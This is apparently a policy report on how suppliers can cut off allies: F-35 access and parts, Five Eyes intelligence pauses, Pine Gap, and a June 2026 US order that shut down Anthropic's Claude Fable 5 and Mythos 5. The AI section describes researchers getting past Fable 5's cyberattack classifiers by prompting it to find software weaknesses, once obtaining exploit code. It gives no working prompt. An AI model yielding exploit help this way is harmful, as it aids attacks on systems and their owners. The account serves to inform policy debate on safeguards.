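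The Turkish foreign ministry called Turkey's removal from the F-35 program unilateral and unjustified. Washington had a serious reason, because each user of the F-35 can endanger the secrets that protect all the others, and TWZ notes that other partners supported the decision. But Turkey did not get its jets, and no neutral body decided whether the S-400 was as dangerous as the Americans said. Making 900 of the jet's parts gave Turkey surprisingly little protection, because the Pentagon could pay to replace them and let Turkish factories keep working until the new suppliers were ready. Britain could not do the same when Germany withheld whole sections of the Typhoon.

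The United Arab Emirates faced a similar condition before it had bought any F-35s. President Biden paused a proposed sale of 50 jets over the country's contract with Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, and the Emirates dropped the talks in December 2021. Turkey, by contrast, lost money it had already spent and factory work it was already doing.

### Israel's exception

Israel has the most freedom of any foreign user. TWZ describes it as the only one to have negotiated the right to install its own software, operate outside ALIS and ODIN, and do the heaviest maintenance itself. Israel has added its own electronic warfare equipment, weapons, and a layer of software that runs on top of the aircraft's operating system. It also has a special aircraft for testing these changes.

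Israel is officially an export customer, not a development partner, yet it got more freedom than Britain, which paid $2 billion for the highest level of partnership. A partner's share of the cost was therefore a poor guide to how independently it could operate the aircraft. Israel probably got better terms because of its close security relationship with Washington, its strong electronics industry and its insistence on those terms before it bought.

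Even Israel is not fully independent. It still needs spare parts from abroad, although it seems to have some additional sources, and the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing lists it among the countries that pay for American help with mission data. Israel could probably fight for longer than other users after a cut-off but could not maintain the fleet indefinitely.

The other F-35 buyers have less control than Israel but more security than Turkey had in 2019. They can fly the aircraft without asking permission and help write their own mission data, but they rely on a support system that the United States can cut them off from.

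### Dutch parts for Israel

Organisations in a smaller partner country have also tried to stop another country's use of the F-35. The Netherlands hosts one of the regional warehouses for the shared pool of parts, at Woensdrecht, and the American-owned parts there need Dutch permission to leave the country. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, the Dutch government let shipments to Israel continue. Three organisations, Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum, took the government to court.

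On 12 February 2024 an appeal court in The Hague found a clear risk that Israel would use the jets in serious violations of the laws of war, and gave the Dutch government seven days to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel. The government complied but appealed. On 3 October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the government, not the appeal court, should make this assessment. It gave ministers six weeks to reconsider the export licence and kept the ban in place until they had done so.

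The ban lasted more than a year and a half, and Israel kept flying its F-35s throughout. It could get parts from the United States and other sites in the pool. In July 2024 another Dutch court refused to extend the ban to parts that were sent to other countries and might later reach Israel. The campaigners still partly succeeded, because they wanted their own country to stop contributing whether or not that grounded any aircraft.

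In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 arms export licences for Israel but exempted F-35 parts sent to the shared pool. Ministers said they could not keep these parts from Israel without disrupting the whole international fleet. The High Court in London rejected a challenge to the exemption in June 2025. The Dutch, by contrast, could refuse to ship parts from one warehouse, but this would have little effect on Israel. Neither government had a practical way to cut off supplies to one country alone. The United States, which owns the pool and allocates its parts, probably does.

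### The grounding of October 2018

Grounding the aircraft for safety was much easier. On 28 September 2018 an American F-35B crashed in South Carolina after its pilot ejected. Investigators suspected a faulty fuel tube in the engine. On 11 October the Joint Program Office announced that the American services and their foreign partners had suspended F-35 flights while they inspected the whole fleet, which then numbered more than 300 aircraft.

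The programme office coordinated the halt, but each country was responsible for its own jets. Britain paused some flights but continued trials aboard the carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth with aircraft it had cleared. Israel also suspended flights, but said its jets would be ready if it needed them for operations. Mechanics replaced suspect tubes, and aircraft whose tubes were sound could fly again immediately. By 15 October more than 80% of the fleet was back in service.

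Central control helped here because Lockheed Martin and the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, could tell every operator what to look for, and nobody had to negotiate over whose warning to believe. All the partners had a strong interest in keeping their own pilots alive. The arrangement would work less well if the lead nation missed a fault or was slow to admit one, because the other users have limited access to the data needed to find it themselves.

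### What buyers decided

Canada had planned to buy 88 F-35s but had committed to only the first 16 when it began reviewing the rest in March 2025, partly because of a trade dispute with Washington. The review was still going on in February 2026. Portugal, which had not ordered any, also said in March 2025 that it was reconsidering its options. Spain ruled out the F-35 in August 2025 in favour of European aircraft. One of the European projects it was counting on, a joint fighter with France and Germany, collapsed in June 2026.

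No existing customer had left the program by March 2026, when GAO's list still included all of the seven partners and 12 other buyers that the Congressional Research Service had listed in late 2024. Switzerland did decide in December 2025 to buy fewer than the 36 jets it had planned, because the price had risen beyond its budget. Belgium planned to buy 11 more jets, and Britain chose 12 nuclear-capable F-35As.

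Part of the explanation is that leaving is slow and expensive. Bronk estimated that Britain would need a decade and a vast investment to create a credible force without the F-35. A country worried about American reliability also has to consider what it would fly in the meantime. Denmark had more reason than most to worry, because President Trump was demanding Greenland, a Danish territory. In March 2025 Rasmus Jarlov, chairman of the Danish parliament's defence committee, said he regretted his part in choosing the F-35, but in October Denmark announced it would buy 16 more.

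## Intelligence alliances and the right to withhold

An intelligence agency can stop sending reports to an ally within hours, whereas an air force can't quickly replace its F-35s. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared intercepted communications since the 1940s, in an alliance now usually called the Five Eyes. They have paused sharing several times without ending the alliance.

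### What the partners agreed to share

Britain and the United States signed their agreement on communications intelligence on 5 March 1946, according to *UKUSA Agreement Release*, a history page from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government. The agreement was extended to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to the NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, did not officially acknowledge the agreement until 2006, and the text became public only in 2010.

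The main terms already appear in NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), a draft that officials from both countries approved that November. A 1956 redraft, released with NSA's *Amendment No. 4 to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955), keeps them almost word for word. The partners exchange what they get from intercepting foreign communications, breaking codes, translating messages and studying how foreign networks operate. They share by default, and AP's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* quotes a promise to supply this intelligence "without request and as a matter of routine".

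| Subject | Can one partner withhold it or act alone? |
|---|---|
| Intercepts, translations and other products | Only if the other agrees to the exception |
| Methods and techniques | Yes, after describing to the other what it is withholding |
| The source of a raw intercept | Yes, without explanation |
| Dealing with a third country on communications intelligence | No |
| Giving intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially | No, the other must consent each time |
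| Ending the whole agreement | Yes, at any time, on notice |

The rule on sources comes from NSA's *Appendix A to British-U.S. C.I. Agreement* (1946) and the appendices released with it.

The third-party rule bars a recipient of intelligence from passing it to outsiders without the supplier's consent. Governments rarely publish the rule's wording, but Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) reproduces a version from a 1961 security agreement between Britain and the United States. Under that agreement, the recipient may not release information to a third government without approval. It also "will not use the information for other than the purpose given", so the supplier has a say over how its ally uses the information as well as who sees it.

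### A veto over one's own contribution

Under the agreement, neither government could withhold a batch of decrypted messages without the other's consent, although either could end the whole agreement by giving notice. In practice, withholding a batch is much easier than ending the agreement, because a partner can't tell what it isn't receiving. Even when a government gives notice that it is withholding a technique, it decides for itself how much description is enough.

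Each agency also chooses its own work. Under the 1946 appendices, either side could suggest tasks to the other, which promised to try to act on useful suggestions but was not required to follow them. If New Zealand objected to an American operation, it could withhold its own intercepts, but the Americans could continue with their own and whatever the other three supplied.

The third-party rule lets each partner veto the disclosure of intelligence it supplied. An analyst who has used British and Australian material in a report needs both governments' permission to show the report to France, or has to write a version without that material. No court enforces the rule, but a partner that breaks it can expect to receive less intelligence in future, which is a serious penalty for agencies that expect to work together for decades.

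The early terms were less equal for the smaller members. The American side promised to make no arrangements with Australian or New Zealand agencies except through London or with its approval. For arrangements with Canadian agencies, it only had to ask for London's views first. All three countries had to obey the security rules, but they were not parties to the agreement that set them.

### Kissinger cuts off Britain

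In 1973 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wanted Western Europe to join the United States in a declaration that tied trade and defence together. He expected Britain to help him draft it privately. But Edward Heath, the prime minister, had just taken Britain into the European Economic Community (EEC). He told Nixon that Britain would share their discussions with every EEC member, while keeping the EEC's own discussions from Washington.

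That August, Kissinger told Nixon, "I'm cutting them off from intelligence special information they are getting here," according to the State Department's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between President Nixon and the President's Assistant*. The agency heads would carry out the order under the pretext of a review of all such relationships.

It is unclear how much stopped. Richard Aldrich's history of GCHQ, quoted by the blog Western Independent, reports that exchange halted the next day and that the NSA "went quiet". Middle East Eye's *British diplomats probed Kissinger on possible use of force against Saudis* says that the CIA and NSA largely ignored the order. Both accounts could be partly true if the agencies withheld some finished reports but continued the routine exchange of intercepts. The heads of the NSA and GCHQ managed much of that exchange directly, and by 1956 they had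 agreed not to "over-formalise" it.

Heath's government took the threat seriously, and its Joint Intelligence Committee discussed the problem at four meetings in August and September. Robb's *A strained partnership* describes how Britain agreed to talk to Washington separately again, dropped its plan to give the EEC full records, and began briefing the Americans on the EEC's discussions. But Britain still refused to tie trade to defence, which was what Kissinger wanted most.

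The result can't be attributed to the intelligence cut alone, because Kissinger had also arranged for the Pentagon to postpone talks on upgrading Britain's Polaris missiles. Britain depended on American help for that work and had no quick substitute. The Treasury Secretary was also to stop sharing special information on monetary talks.

Britain could also withhold the use of its bases. When war broke out in the Middle East that October, the Americans wanted to fly spy aircraft from bases in Britain and Cyprus. Heath imposed heavy restrictions, and the quarrel lasted until the summer of 1974, according to the University of Warwick. State Department officials listed ways to put pressure on Britain. But in January 1974 Nixon approved American help with the Polaris upgrade, according to the State Department's *United Kingdom, 1973–1976*.

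### New Zealand's ship ban

In February 1985 New Zealand refused a visit by the American destroyer USS *Buchanan* because Washington would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. Within weeks the United States cancelled military exercises with New Zealand and cut much of the intelligence it supplied, especially on military matters. Australia kept working with New Zealand, but the third-party rule prevented it from passing on American material.

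The exchange of signals intelligence continued. The secret 1985–86 annual report of New Zealand's interception agency, made public in 2006, showed that the NSA was still supplying the agency with raw intercepts from the South Pacific. To punish New Zealand fully, the Americans would have had to give up some useful coverage from its listening stations.

The pressure did not change New Zealand's policy. The United States suspended its promise to defend New Zealand in 1986, and New Zealand put its ban on nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships into law the following year. The ban was popular with voters, and New Zealand had no nearby enemy that would have made the loss of American intelligence urgent. Washington did not fully restore intelligence links until 2009, when the ban was still in force.

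### Ukraine in March 2025

Ukraine was in a much weaker position because it was fighting a war and relied on American intelligence to find targets and warn of attacks. On 28 February 2025, President Trump and President Zelensky argued publicly in the White House. Trump paused military aid on 3 March, and two days later the CIA director confirmed a pause in intelligence sharing.

American officials gave different accounts of the scope of the pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine, particularly on whether warnings of incoming attacks continued. The pause did affect information used to strike Russian targets. The US government also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that Washington had bought from Maxar, an American company. European allies could still share their own intelligence, but they needed permission to share American material.

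Russian troops recaptured most of the land Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region over the following days. Losing American intelligence probably made the Ukrainian retreat harder, but Russian attacks on the supply road had already put the position in danger. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and Washington restored aid and intelligence that day. A week earlier, after the aid pause but before the CIA confirmed the intelligence pause, Zelensky had said he was ready to negotiate, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two pauses.

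The episode gave Ukraine a strong reason to find other suppliers. In January 2026 President Macron said that France was providing two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence, a figure outsiders can't check.

### British intelligence and the boat strikes

Later in 2025 Britain withheld some intelligence from the United States. Britain has territories in the Caribbean and had long helped the Americans find boats suspected of carrying drugs. It usually sent the information to a joint task force in Florida so that the US Coast Guard could stop the boats, arrest the crews and seize the drugs, according to Zavadska in *Britain partially halts intelligence sharing with US over fears of boat strikes*. In September the American military began destroying suspected boats and killing the people aboard.

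On 11 November CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing this intelligence more than a month earlier because it believed the strikes were illegal. Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes* (2025) noted that the government did not deny the report. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the United States remained Britain's closest intelligence ally. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called CNN's story false.

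Other partners set their own limits. Canada wanted to keep working with the Coast Guard but did not want its intelligence used for lethal strikes, according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025). *Letter to Director Gabbard Regarding Intelligence Sharing* (Himes and Castro, 2025) cites Colombia's order to suspend communications with American security agencies for as long as the strikes continued. It also quotes Dutch intelligence chiefs who had begun to withhold some information, including on Russia.

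Canada's approach preserves the useful part of the cooperation but relies on the recipient to respect the limit. If Britain made a similar request, the 1961 rule that information be used only for its stated purpose might support it, since arresting a crew and killing it are very different purposes. But Britain would find it hard to prove that a particular tip had led to a strike. Withholding the tip avoids that problem, though it may let some drugs through.

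Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* (2025), published that November, put the death toll from the strikes at 83. The British decision did not stop them. Two days after CNN's report, Washington announced Operation Southern Spear against "narcoterrorists", according to Human Rights Watch's *US Other Countries Should Push Back on Lawless Executions at Sea* (2025). The Americans had other ways to find boats, so Britain could limit its own part in the killings but not prevent them.

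| Interruption | How quickly it began | How long it lasted | Did the other side change its policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States to Britain, 1973 | Within a day, by one account | Probably weeks | On private talks, but not on linking trade to defence |
| United States to New Zealand, 1985 | Within weeks | Until 2009, in part | No |
| United States to Ukraine, 2025 | Almost at once | About a week | It accepted a ceasefire proposal |
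| Britain to the United States, 2025 | Within about six weeks of the first strike | At least several weeks | No |

The speed of a cut-off seems to matter less than whether the other side can do without the intelligence. Ukraine couldn't do without it for long, though it was also losing weapons deliveries. New Zealand could manage without it, as could the United States in the Caribbean.

### Pine Gap and "full knowledge and concurrence"

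Withholding intelligence is harder when two countries staff the same base. Americans and Australians work together at Pine Gap, near Alice Springs in central Australia. The base controls American satellites that intercept signals across several continents, and relays warnings of missile launches. Australia published the 1966 agreement that set up the base, and a 1998 extension keeps the agreement in force "until terminated".

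Hosting a base did not guarantee Australia a say in its use. When the United States put its forces on higher alert in October 1973, it sent the order through North West Cape, a naval communications station in Western Australia, without telling the Australian prime minister, Gough Whitlam.

Since the 1980s Australian governments have said that such facilities operate with Australia's "full knowledge and concurrence". Stephen Smith, then defence minister, defined the phrase in Parliament in 2013. Full knowledge means that Australia understands in detail every capability on its territory. Concurrence means that Australia approves the presence of that capability or function, but not necessarily each activity or task.

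Australia can therefore refuse a new antenna or a new type of mission, or withdraw its consent to an existing one. The formula does not require Australia's approval for an order to track a particular telephone, or for a strike that American forces later carry out using the result. An Australian on duty could report a worrying task to Canberra, but the information might already have left the base.

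Defenders say that Australians hold senior jobs throughout Pine Gap and would notice if its purpose changed. They also argue that Australia receives intelligence it could not afford to collect alone, and that early warning and arms-control monitoring make nuclear war less likely. Having Australians inside gives the formula more substance than the 1952 promise about American bombers in Britain, which depended on officials in Washington asking Britain first.

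Critics are more worried about what Pine Gap helps the United States do. Privacy International points out that intelligence from the base supports drone strikes. Malcolm Fraser, a former conservative prime minister, argued in 2014 that the base could make it impossible for Australia to stay out of an American war. Desmond Ball, the scholar who did most to reveal the base's work, had defended it for decades for its role in arms control, but said that year he could no longer do so.

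The critics are right that approving a capability gives Australia only weak control over its use, especially when the same satellite can check a treaty or locate a person for a missile. In an extreme case Australia could close the site, since it controls the land and the roads. The Americans would lose a ground station that would take years to replace. Australia would probably lose much intelligence, and perhaps American goodwill over the nuclear-powered submarines it hopes to buy, so it could threaten closure only over something very serious.

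### Binyam Mohamed and the control of secrets

Intelligence can also contribute to mistreatment in a partner's prisons. Pakistan arrested Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, in April 2002. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, sent an officer to question him there. He spent most of the next seven years in American custody. He said that the Americans had sent him to Morocco and that interrogators there had tortured him. MI5 continued to supply the Americans with questions for him.

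In 2008 Mohamed was at Guantanamo Bay and facing a possible military trial. He asked the High Court in London to order the British government to disclose documents that supported his account. The judges found that the government had a duty to help him, but they left seven paragraphs out of their public judgment. These summarised what the Americans had told MI5 about his treatment in 2002, including sleep deprivation, shackling and threats.

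David Miliband, the foreign secretary, argued that the information belonged to the United States and that Washington might share less if Britain published it. His concern was reasonable, because a country that can't rely on an ally to keep its intelligence secret has good reason to withhold it, even when a tip could save lives. Mohamed's lawyers and several news organisations replied that the rule existed to protect sources and methods, not to hide wrongdoing.

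The High Court accepted the government's argument in February 2009 but ordered publication that October. The Court of Appeal upheld the order on 10 February 2010. It gave great weight to a partner's control of its secrets but did not treat that control as absolute. It upheld the order because an American judge had already accepted Mohamed's account of his treatment in a public ruling, so the British paragraphs revealed little that was new. The decision was narrow, and a court might well have kept the paragraphs secret if nothing had been made public in America.

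The White House said it was disappointed, but the alliance continued. Parliament then gave partners more protection through the Justice and Security Act 2013. The Act stopped courts from ordering the release of sensitive intelligence to help someone with another case, as they had for Mohamed, and allowed more secret hearings in civil cases.

In July 2010 the British government published rules for officers dealing with prisoners held by other countries, and in 2020 it replaced them with a revised version. Officers may not go ahead if they know or believe that torture will take place. If there is a real risk of it, they must try to reduce the risk, for example by getting assurances, and consult ministers if the risk remains. The presumption is then against sharing, but sharing is not banned outright. An independent commissioner checks how the agencies apply the rules. The rules cover intelligence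 about detainees, so they don't directly settle what Britain should do about a boat that an ally may destroy.

Rules were clearly needed. In 2018 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee found that, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, British agencies had kept supplying questions or intelligence to partners in 232 cases despite knowing or suspecting mistreatment.

Britain paid compensation to Mohamed and other former Guantanamo prisoners in 2010 without admitting liability. The United States sent Maher Arar, a Canadian, to Syria after Canadian police supplied inaccurate information about him. He was tortured there, and Canada later paid him C$10.5 million. The United States had held both men but did not compensate either of them.

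### Why the alliance has lasted

The Five Eyes alliance has lasted longer than most joint weapons projects, partly because its members have to agree on so little. For the Typhoon, four governments had to settle on one design, and each factory needed parts from the others. Intelligence partners can disagree about a war and still exchange reports on terrorism. When one of them withholds something, the others receive less intelligence but are not left with an unfinished weapon.

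Interception agencies also always need new material, so the smaller partners keep something to trade even though the United States contributes far more. A station in Cyprus or New Zealand can pick up signals that a bigger budget in Maryland can't easily replace. Britain, by contrast, lost leverage over the atomic bomb as American plants took over the work, and the January 1943 cut-off left it with little to offer.

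Secrecy has probably helped too, by letting agencies keep working together while politicians argue in public. But it also makes the agencies harder to supervise. Governments have interpreted the third-party rule to cover their own oversight bodies, so a parliamentary committee may need a foreign agency's permission to read a document in its own government's files. Privacy International suggests an explicit exemption for oversight bodies in both countries, which seems a modest request, since their members can be required to keep the same secrets.

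The weaker partners also lose some freedom in foreign policy. Heath gave way on private talks to protect Britain's access to American intelligence, and other leaders may have avoided a quarrel before anybody threatened them, which would leave little evidence. A partner that has relied on American reports for years may no longer have the linguists, satellites or analysts to replace them. It may not notice a small cut, because Washington doesn't have to announce one.

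## The United States cuts off allied access to frontier AI in 2026

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Within hours, the company had disabled its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer in the world. The US government had neither consulted nor warned its allies.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations, which used it to defend computer networks under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack.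 Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that a request that narrowly got past them would still be far from dangerous.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, got past Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it to identify weaknesses in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and by the government's account it refused. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cites reports that the company had ninety minutes to decide.

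Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote that Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, 2026). A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The order therefore covered a bank in Paris, a Canadian working in Boston, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

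The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It could be sure of complying only by switching the models off for everyone, including Americans, though its older models stayed available. The ban on foreign staff may have made the safeguards harder to repair, because some of the researchers who could do that work were probably not American.

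### How dangerous was the bypass?

Lutnick told Anthropic he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both the government's case and the company's. The government had some reason to worry about what Fable could do without its safeguards. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an earlier Mythos model found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours during a government test.

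Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The weaknesses the model found this way were minor and already known. The company argued that if such a finding justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. Its later tests supported this argument. Three less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses, and every model Anthropic tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

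Anthropic was not a neutral judge, but other evidence supports its assessment. Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. The government published no technical case that outsiders could check. Based on the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that this bypass gave attackers little they did not already have.

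Officials who receive an alarming report about a model already in public use may need to act before they can verify it, since an attacker could do lasting damage in a weekend. But a short halt during an investigation is easier to defend than an open-ended order with no stated test for lifting it. On 18 June, four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick what the test was, who would decide whether it had been met, and whether other public models had the same abilities.

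The government's motives were harder to judge because of its quarrel with Anthropic. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company earlier that year, and its head, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. But a week after the shutdown, President Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he did not see it as a security threat, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

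### Is using a model an export?

American export law covers goods, software and "technology", defined as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The Commerce Department can send one company a private notice, called an "is informed" letter, that imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

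Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department gave two legal grounds for its letter to Anthropic. The first was its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which an expert told Reuters it had never used before. The second was its power to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries.

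The government relied on the idea of a "deemed export" to cover foreigners inside the United States. If an American firm shows controlled technology to a French engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to France. It is less clear what a company shows a customer who types a question into a hosted model. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

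| What is controlled | Which foreigners this reaches | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Mainly Anthropic's own staff | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers, such as code for an attack | Users who obtain them | Arguably, if the answer is information needed to make or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the model | Every user | Doubtfully |

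The June order applied even to hosted models, whose customers receive only answers and never the weights. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to such use. The bill would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power.

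The government's best answer is that access can give away some of what the weights contain through distillation, in which a rival asks a model enormous numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Sharing object code with a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously work backwards from it to the original program. The letter's worldwide reach is also hard to reconcile with a rule about military intelligence in named countries.

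Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. By then the models had been offline for eleven days. Anthropic had obeyed within hours because it faced criminal penalties, so a doubtful legal theory was as effective as a sound one during the shutdown. The department had now improvised, at least for hosted AI, the domestic institution for cutting off other countries that Farrell and Newman had found missing in 2019.

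Christakis thinks the department chose export law because it was the strongest tool available. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, but no statute clearly let them order a company to stop serving Americans. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly argues that officials knew a ban on foreigners would force a complete shutdown, which would mean the government used a law about foreigners to take the model away from Americans.

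### How the models came back

The United States lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

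In between, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. These safety commitments are useful, and they cover testing and warning better than most arms agreements between allies did. But Anthropic made them only to the U.S. government, so a British or Japanese ministry that relied on Fable 5 had no such promise of a warning. The Commerce Department could also restrict access again.

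### What the allies asked for

G7 leaders met at Evian, France, three days after the shutdown. Several delegations asked Lutnick about a scheme to exempt "trusted partners" from the ban, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). The diplomats had not settled whether a partner would be a country or a company. A government admitted as a partner could decide which of its hospitals and banks to protect, while a scheme for companies would leave that choice to Washington.

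The summit ended on 17 June with a joint statement on studying the economic effects of frontier AI, but no agreement on access. At a lunch with the leaders, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada supported the idea, but nothing binding came of it.

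Allied leaders differed in how strongly they criticized the order. President Macron called it a "strictly nationalist" reaction and warned that American AI firms could lose value if access could be turned off like a light switch (Newsday, 2026). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, and said it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best ones (iTnews, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said the shutdown showed a need to "build out and diversify". Earlier that month, his government had announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*).

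Later in June, the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of chips and critical minerals for AI. The EU had bargaining power because Washington needs European help to reduce its dependence on Chinese minerals. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that France dropped its objections after receiving informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American controls on chip exports. Copying them could have hurt ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington for the signing hoping above all for guaranteed access to American chips and models, but he came home without it (Reiners, 2026).

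Europe therefore protected an already strong industry but got nothing in the areas where it was weak. It might have done better to withhold its signature until it had a written promise on access, though the United States could probably have waited longer. The promise would also have needed terms on who could suspend access, for what reasons and with how much notice.

Allies then got some access without a treaty. After the controls ended, Anthropic and the administration continued a plan to bring 150 more organisations in over 15 countries into Project Glasswing. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the European Commission was still negotiating for access to Mythos in July and said it could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that partners should help set the controls instead of having them imposed.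 By October the EU and Canada were preparing a partnership pact, partly to strengthen their bargaining position and look for alternatives to American AI.

### Is there a kill switch over Europe?

Within hours of the order, politicians across Europe were calling it a kill switch. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, said it refuted everyone who had claimed that Washington would never order such a disruption. Christakis and Reiners both think this reading is wrong. Americans lost the models too, which makes it unlikely that the order was meant to punish Europe. Reiners adds that the White House could coerce its allies without ordering some of its most profitable companies to stop selling.

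They are probably right about the motive, and the immediate damage was limited. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's older models kept running, and no European bank had yet received Mythos.

However, a country can be vulnerable to a supplier that means it no harm. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said that Europe and Canada could be "in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lost access to advanced models. Unlike an F-35 fleet, a hosted model stops working as soon as access is cut off. The next shutdown might come after a model has been part of a country's cyber-defences for a year, when no older model can do the job.

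Allies also had some protection in June because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart by nationality. Washington could not cut off Europeans without angering American businesses, which gave it a strong reason to end the ban quickly. That protection will weaken if companies learn to verify nationality. Lutnick's list of approved organisations already restored one model to selected American users while most foreign users waited. With a reliable identity check, a future administration could cut off a single country without interrupting service for anyone else.

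Reiners wants Washington to guarantee its allies access to American AI. Even an informal guarantee would help, because the United States would lose some trust by breaking it. But a later president could withdraw it as easily as Truman narrowed Roosevelt's promises to Britain. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios about a more cautious approach, in which governments would join Pax Silica and work with American companies where they could, and "build around what we can't".

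### The appeal of models nobody can recall

For many governments, avoiding dependence on American AI means using open-weight models, which Washington cannot switch off. The leading ones, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, are Chinese. Reiners considers them comparable to American models and much cheaper to run. He worries that Europe will find them irresistible just as it has begun to take the security risks of Chinese technology seriously.

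The June dispute made them look even better. Anthropic's own tests showed that Kimi K2.7 could do the same work that had alarmed Washington, and no export order could have withdrawn that model. The order therefore kept allied defenders from using Fable 5, while attackers could still use a free model to find the same flaws. It did keep everyone from using Fable's stronger abilities, in case somebody found a wider bypass.

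A country that owns a large model's weights still needs advanced chips to run it, and most of those come from American designers. The EU has no guarantee of access to these either. A downloaded model may also have hidden faults that its users cannot find, and it slowly falls behind the newest models. For cyber-defence that could matter within months, since attackers will be using newer models. An ally could sensibly use a hosted model day to day and keep an open-weight one in reserve, provided that it tests the reserve before it needs it.

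### From voluntary testing to permission

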